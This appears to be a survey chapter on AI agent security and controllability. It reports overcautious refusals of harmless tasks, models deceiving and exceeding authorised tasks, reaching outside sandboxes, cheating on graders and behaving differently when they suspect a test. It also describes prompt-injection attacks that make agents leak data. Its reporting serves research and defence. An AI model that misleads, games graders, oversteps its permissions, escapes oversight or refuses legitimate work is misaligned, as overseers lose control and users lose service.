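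This labelling is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data goes and restricts how people and programs may use it. In *Flowsh* (2026), a label can be a list of permitted readers. Combined data keeps only the readers on both lists, so combining data never adds readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

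### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's protection and its loss of completed tasks both appear similar across studies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. These tests may overstate the loss in real use. For example, Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions, so a task would count as failed if it stopped for a question the user could answer in seconds.

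Some of the loss comes from planning before reading the data. If Bob's email says that the contract he wants is in another message, an ordinary agent can open that message, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it. The rest comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the two by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and then on. With two models, it completed 67% and 71% of tasks without policies and 37.5% with them.

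The policies halved the work done and stopped very few additional attacks. One of the models, MiMo-v2.5, resisted 378 of the 382 attacks in the completed runs with policies off, and all 357 with policies on. This resembles the image classifiers, where the last few points of protection reduced performance the most. But the test favours the fixed plan, since about two-thirds of the banking attacks need a step that a legitimate plan would never contain. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would target the data instead, and the policies would then matter more.

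CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it read 2.8 times and wrote 2.7 times as much text as an undefended agent on the median task. A long plan can waste even more computing power if a policy blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by checking some rules before the plan runs. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the system detects the missing approval and sends the plan back to the planning model for correction.

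Planning without seeing the data is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planning model prepares for every screen the agent might meet, including pop-ups and failed clicks. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent into an existing branch of the plan by making an advertisement look like a pop-up that the plan covers.

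### Dividing the work among several agents

Owners increasingly give large jobs to teams of agents, where a coordinating agent passes pieces of work to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed with three CaMeL agents that protecting each agent separately is not enough. One agent fetched job applications from a database, the coordinator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. The summary included an attacker's order from the database, and the coordinator put it inside its instructions to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

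Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with multi-CaMeL, a design that makes agents pass instructions and data separately. It stopped every attack in their tests, but with most models the agents completed fewer tasks.

#### How the layout of a team affects the loss

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the lost work a better layout could recover. They simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without running a language model. In most of the simulations, a task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulation divided the calls among the agents and marked some calls as sensitive.

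The rules were strict. An agent that handled sensitive data stayed marked for the rest of the task, because it might remember the data, and everything it passed on marked the next agent too. Nothing ever removed a mark. Security researchers call this build-up label creep. Gregory and colleagues measured the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run in a marked agent}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

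They count these calls as losses because a cautious policy might block them.

Suppose a salary agent sends a figure to an accounts agent through a coordinator, and the coordinator becomes marked as a result. If the coordinator later passes a train timetable from a travel agent to a calendar agent, the calendar agent becomes marked too, although the timetable is harmless. A direct link between the travel and calendar agents would prevent this.

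Gregory and colleagues compared each layout with an ideal one that has exactly the direct links the task needs. In a team of five agents with four sensitive calls, the excess loss depended on how the agents were connected.

| Layout | Loss beyond the ideal layout |
|---|---|
| Star: everything passes through one coordinator | about 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy: managers under a supervisor | about 4 points |
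| Ring: each agent has two neighbours | about 3 points |
| Mesh: every agent has a link to every other | none |

Across nine layouts, the loss fell almost steadily as the share of possible links present rose (a rank correlation of −0.96). The loss also tended to be higher where messages had to pass through more agents. Nine layouts are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear, since each extra agent on a route is another that can become marked.

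When Gregory and colleagues increased the team from 5 to 20 agents, the loss fell in every layout, because each agent's memory is a separate compartment. But larger teams also have more links that someone has to monitor. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. A random network of 20 agents with 30% of the possible links would have about 57 and could come close to the mesh's performance. Gregory and colleagues measure the security burden by the number of links, because each one could carry a threat somewhere unexpected. The attack on the job applications supports this choice, since it succeeded at a link between two protected agents.

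Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents, for example by giving one agent all the banking work, reduced the loss in every layout. It helped the ideal layout most, so the gap between it and the others grew.

Even the ideal layout had a substantial loss. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% by definition. Any call that uses a sensitive call's result is also marked, wherever it runs, and an agent that has made a sensitive call stays marked even when it does unrelated work. Direct links prevent only the marks that agents get from relaying other agents' messages.

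The simulation probably overstates the practical loss, because a real policy would allow many sensitive actions, such as sending a salary figure to the payroll office. Its comparison of layouts is more useful. The star layout did worst in the table, and it is essentially the coordinator-and-specialists arrangement that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as increasingly common.

### Removing labels safely

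Since layout alone can't solve the problem, Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need a safe way to remove labels. Two other designs show how much work removing labels can recover and what risks it carries.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose plan can declare a piece of outside data trustworthy. On the banking tasks it did about as well as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the owner had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so tracking the file's origin could not distinguish the attack from the legitimate task.

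Kairos, a system by Hempel and colleagues, postpones the decision on whether to block a doubtful action. For example, a coding agent might find an instruction in an installation guide to add a script to a project, which could be routine or an attack. Kairos lets the agent add the script to a temporary copy of the project and continue working. If the script then tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the transfer and discards the script. A second language model reviews doubtful actions, but it can't approve anything that a fixed rule forbids.

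Kairos completed 85.1% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when doubtful actions were reviewed, but only 42.7% when it blocked them all without review. Blocking them all did not measurably reduce the share of successful attacks.

Suppose again that the dental practice gets 1,000 requests and 10 attacks a month, and that each completed request is worth $5. Based on the AgentDojo figures, Kairos would complete 471 more requests a month than CaMeL but let through 0.25 more attacks. Kairos is therefore better as long as a successful attack does less than about $9,400 of damage.

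This threshold would fall if attackers adapted to Kairos. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and AgentDojo simulates its tools, so it did not test how well the system isolates a real computer. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Much of this loss occurred because later steps depended on an action Kairos was still holding.

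### What companies ship

Commercial agents often use simpler limits. Many ask for confirmation before a payment or another action that is hard to undo, and coding agents often run in a sandbox, an isolated area with access to only some files and connections. Some products also have restricted modes that switch off risky tools or live connections. These modes give up whole categories of work in exchange for protection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend this trade-off.

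Isolation can add very little delay. The sandbox in Kairos added about two thousandths of a second to each file operation, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. But a sandbox can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the access it needs for its work.

Users tend to stop reading confirmation prompts when the right answer is almost always "yes". In the harmless AgentDojo runs, Kairos allowed 83% of actions automatically and sent the rest to its reviewing model, which approved all but one. If a person had reviewed those actions instead, "yes" would have been the right answer nearly every time. A user who approves everything provides no more protection than a Patriot operator who does the same. Tiredness can also make people less careful. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

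Models can also protect themselves by refusing tasks, but this makes them less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo. The 52 apparently include any task refused in at least one of their three set-ups, because the model completed 67 tasks when it had no added defence. They suspect that the model recognised the tasks as a security test, so it may refuse much less often in ordinary use.

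### Whether stronger models will resist unaided

If models learn to ignore injections by themselves, owners could avoid most of these losses in usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues found some support for this when they split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and tested five models on 949 attacks each. They set no policies, so the losses they measured come only from fixed plans and restricted communication.

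| Model | Attacks that succeed, no added defence | Tasks completed, no added defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (tasks it did not refuse) | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

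The attack figure for Fable 5 covers all 949 cases. Flash Lite's low attack rate may reflect weakness, since it also failed most of its legitimate tasks. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are capable and still resisted almost every attack, which reverses the pattern of 2024. If attackers used only these messages, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lower its performance by 13 points without making it more secure.

With no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test, and attackers can write new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general resistance, and they cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks against every leading model tested. Scores against fixed attacks are therefore provisional, as they were for image classifiers.

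*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against an attacker that adapts, by having a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Hempel and colleagues report these results:

| Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 46.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 36.3% |
| Injection detector | 15.4% |
| Kairos | 8.8% |
| Progent | 7.7% |

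This attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so an attacker who knew how the defence worked could do better. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, weak model, so the results are better evidence about the defences than about what the best models can resist.

Stronger models may need restriction less, and may also lose less performance under it because they write better plans. In the team test, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 40 points, GPT-5.5's by about 13 and Fable 5's by about 7. The trend is uneven, though. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21.

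Better resistance to hijacking would also encourage owners to give agents more authority, and Choi's deployment model is based on this pattern. If attacks succeed a tenth as often against a new model but its owner lets it handle 20 times as much money, the expected loss from each attempted attack doubles.

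## Reasoning models: whether training for capability weakens obedience

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train it to solve hard problems, and the same training can change how well it follows instructions. Experiments in 2025 found that training for reasoning made some models less obedient, and that training for safety made some models worse at reasoning. Later methods aim to reduce these losses, and some of the newest models are both more capable and more restrained in tests. But the models also increasingly infer that they may be in a test, which makes the results harder to trust.

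### How rewards for finished tasks can teach shortcuts

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, the program (the grader) scores every attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation, the weight of attempt *i* depends on how its reward *r* compares with the rest of its group:

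$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a user asks for an answer in Spanish, and the model solves the problem in two of eight attempts. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each wrong attempt gets a weight of −0.58. Each correct one gets +1.73, even if it is in English, because the grader checks only the number. If the model is slightly better at maths in English, training will gradually teach it to ignore the request for Spanish.

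Training can reward shortcuts for the same reason. A coding model can get full marks by writing a program that passes the grader's tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. An agent can also get more reward by overstepping its instructions. If it needs a file it has no permission to open, stopping to ask may end the attempt with no reward, while opening the file and finishing the task brings a reward of 1. A grader that also checked permissions would remove this incentive, but only for the violations its designers had thought of.

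### Obedience on maths problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions. Each problem came with one to three instructions about the form of the answer, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The most obedient model, Qwen3-14B, followed all its instructions on only 50.7% of the problems. The instructions also made most models worse at maths. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

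Among the 23 models that Fu and colleagues compared, those that solved more maths problems also tended to follow more instructions, with a correlation of about 0.77. This is at odds with their conclusion that models that reason better often obey less. They also note that four of the weaker models seldom solved a problem and followed its instructions at the same time, but chance alone would produce much the same result. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and followed the instructions on 28%, so it would do both only 9% of the time even if the two skills were unrelated.

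Their training experiment is better evidence because it starts from the same model each time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed all instructions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model's solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format bonus | 14.5% | 24.8% |

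Imitation followed by reinforcement learning more than doubled maths accuracy and halved obedience. The format bonus, which rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, recovered most of the lost obedience but lowered maths accuracy by under four points. Obedience also fell with three other starting models under the standard methods, but each drop was two to nine problems out of 420, which is little more than noise.

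None of these methods rewarded the model for following the user's instructions, although a program could have checked whether it followed each one. The experiment therefore shows what happens without training for obedience, but not how much maths ability a model would lose with it.

Longer reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues further trained a small DeepSeek model with different limits on response length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

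| Length limit in training | Followed all instructions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The 8,000-token version is worse than the 4,000-token version on both measures, so it is not on the frontier. With the 4,000-token limit, the model gained almost four points of accuracy and failed to follow the instructions on only one more problem than before.

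Fu and colleagues suspect that models follow instructions less well after long reasoning because the instruction is then too far from the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed all its instructions rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. With the smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, and the share of individual instructions it followed rose by less than one percentage point.

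Users can also give instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use or how long to think. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best of the open models it tested followed these instructions less than 25% of the time, and that compliance fell further on harder tasks. This matters for controllability because supervisors often read a model's reasoning to see what it is about to do.

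### Safety training and reasoning scores

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the reverse effect, how much capability a reasoning model loses when it is trained for safety. Safety here means refusing harmful requests, so the model has to obey its developer's rules instead of its user. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary Qwen model, and trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The responses in DirectRefusal contain short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. An automatic judge then counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

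| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead of SafeChain | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. SafeChain then halved that share but lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training.

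DirectRefusal may exaggerate the conflict, since a thousand examples of answering almost without thinking could teach a model to think less about everything. The near-perfect safety score it produces is also less impressive because a model that refused every request would score even better. A third of the reasoning average comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions.

The loss also depended on the model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 1 point while cutting its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of another model, LIMO-32B, by 8 points and slightly increased its harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, which therefore resembled the first model's own. Jiang and colleagues, who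 created SafeChain, had reported that it could improve both safety and some reasoning scores.

### Methods that aim to shrink the loss

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as a quantity to measure for each model:

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

Here *J*<sub>r</sub> is reasoning performance, *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the model before safety training, and *θ* is the same model afterwards. There is a tax only if the difference is negative. SAVeR² proposes a method to improve safety without lowering *J*<sub>r</sub>. The method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards.

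Other researchers change the examples or protect parts of the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several such attempts. RPSA freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. R1-ACT uses examples that prompt the model to apply safety knowledge it already has. Another study found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. That is hard to reconcile with the damage DirectRefusal did, unless the best examples are short but still contain some actual reasoning.

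These methods may not remove the loss entirely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced it but left a slight drop in general performance. One of the better remedies was model merging, which combines the numerical weights of differently trained versions of a model.

Comparisons of finished models are more encouraging. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested 32 models against attempts to make them misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. OpenAI made two of the three, so the ranking may reflect its safety training more than reasoning. The result still shows that a model can be trained to reason without ending up as unsafe as s1.1-32B. The researchers also warn that later training, including training a small model to copy a larger one, may make models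 less safe.

OpenAI reports similar progress in its commercial models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules) significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

### Following the grader instead of the developer

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one striking transcript they selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model disregarded the request because other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

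Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
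2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish.

If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

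They then tested an earlier and a later version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from the same training run. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds that the earlier version would break a promise, and multiplied them by 68 for the later version. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations.

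The later version broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so training had not simply made the model less honest. Training had made it easier to steer, but through the grader's preferences instead of the developer's. That would be harmless if the grader were perfect. If the grader is flawed, the model pursues whatever looks right to the grader, and if there is no grader, nothing keeps the model's behaviour in line with what the developer wants.

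More varied training is the usual remedy when a model has learned the wrong goal, but it may not help here. A model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences receives as much reward as an obedient one, so training does not push it to change. Training that rewards cheating makes the problem worse. After Højmark and colleagues' test model, gpt-oss-120b, learned to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

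The o3 result comes from one training run, and the fictional documents may have had side effects. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break promises less often, probably because they mention honesty so often. OpenAI's safety training might also weaken reward-seeking, or it might only teach the model which answers safety graders prefer.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. But the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it showed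 more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

An agent that can work for a long time without help is valuable partly because it rarely stops to ask. The same training could therefore have produced both the model's main selling point and one of its main faults. This is a guess, because the news reports include no scores for either quality and don't describe how OpenAI trained the model.

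OpenAI tightened its procedures before GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* traces the changes to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After it, the company could no longer count on a sandbox by itself to hold its strongest models. It paused some training and evaluation, and it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Models like GPT-6 Astra must also pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff may use them.

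OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the stricter requirements are slowing releases. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a developer with a close rival has a reason to cut safety rather than accept such a delay. OpenAI accepted the delay and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was short. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to give up any capability to correct the faults.

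### Mythos 5.2 and the weakened sandbox

Anthropic's results suggest that a more capable model can also be more restrained. The company tests its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could reach outside its assigned area. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

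| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos models because of their skill at finding software flaws. Mythos 5.2 is better at this than Mythos 5, yet it overstepped about a thirteenth as often. If the result carries over to real work, most of Mythos 5's overstepping was avoidable.

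Outside tests found a similar change during 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. By December, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

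### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and warned that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

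Suspicion this common could in principle explain the whole improvement in the sandbox. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92% of the scenarios and never overstepped in those, but overstepped as often as Mythos 5 (39%) in the other 8%. Its overall rate would be 0.08 × 39%, or 3.1%, which is the figure Anthropic reported, with no real gain in restraint. This extreme case assumes that suspicion changes behaviour completely.

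Research on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test has given mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. During long tasks, the agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so these tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its performance, in one direction when the description was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

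In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) found a more worrying pattern in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced alongside Mythos 5.2. In a test environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The two studies are compatible because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

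The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Across a wider set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming task. Peralice has the impression that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved only in environments that look like traps.

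Suspicion can therefore bias a safety score in either direction, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use gives a better indication, and OpenAI has started to track the difference directly. The comparison works best for common situations, because the dangerous ones that matter most for safety are rare in ordinary use.

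## Models with hacking ability: restricted access, filters and false refusals

A model that follows its user's instructions perfectly can still do serious harm if the user is a criminal. This became a pressing problem in 2026, when Anthropic trained a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected organisations, then released a filtered version to everyone. The filters blocked many harmless requests at launch and far fewer by November. But a mathematical result from October suggests that part of the trade-off between performance and security will remain as long as a model can't identify who is using it.

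### One skill, two uses

Finding a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. So does writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), which a defender may need to prove that the flaw is serious. Security specialists call such skills dual use. A request to find the flaws in a program can look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it.

Some requests are more suspicious than others. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its filters try to distinguish.

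| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a client's systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
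| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The categories overlap in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, and that whether high-risk work is legitimate or criminal depends on who does it and with whose permission. The text of a request rarely proves who sent it or whether they have permission.

### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

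In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

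Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them repair flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, although that count does not show how many of those flaws older tools would have missed.

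On 9 June Anthropic released its next-generation model in two versions. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity filters removed. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model quickly.

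One restriction was hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in its 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests about advanced AI development. After a day of protest, Anthropic said it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice to hide the filter "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden filter had spared users some interruptions, but they could not know whether a poor answer was the model's best.

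### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI models that check the user's request and the main model's response for harmful content. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that defines which content is allowed and which is blocked, and uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. If a filter is too strict, engineers revise the rules and retrain it.

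Developers also have to choose how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then gets answers only to these probably harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Even an accurate filter can block far more honest users than attackers, because attacks are rare. In the invented example below, 100 of a million requests come from attackers, and the filter catches 99 of them.

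| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | Number | Harmless requests blocked per attack blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 101 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 38 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 5 |

The last two rates come from successive versions of Anthropic's filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the use of computing power by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

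The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), reduced both costs. It uses a cascade, in which a cheap check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The extra computing cost is then

$$\text{extra cost} = c_{\text{cheap}} + p \times c_{\text{full}}$$

where *p* is the share of exchanges that need the full check. If the full check adds 24% to the cost of an answer, the cheap one adds 0.2%, and 3% of exchanges need both, the total is about 0.9%. Exchanges that pass the cheap check also avoid the delay of the full one. Anthropic reported an actual increase of about 1% in computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

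Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable. But these two systems mainly guarded against questions about weapons of mass destruction, which ordinary users seldom ask. Hacking requests are harder to filter because so much legitimate programming resembles them, and a request can remain ambiguous even if better engineering makes the check add almost no overhead.

### What the filters cost Fable 5's users

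The figure of 5% of sessions is an average, so the rate for any one profession could be much higher or lower. If security workers account for 2% of sessions and a filter interrupts all of those, but only 3% of everyone else's, the average is still only 4.9%.

Security professionals reported much more trouble than the average suggests. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner whose tests triggered the filters significantly more often, sometimes because of routine terms such as "impact analysis". *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives two more examples. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, found that asking for secure code could get a user moved to the weaker model, which would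 discourage a habit that defenders want programmers to have. Outside cybersecurity, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the biology filter.

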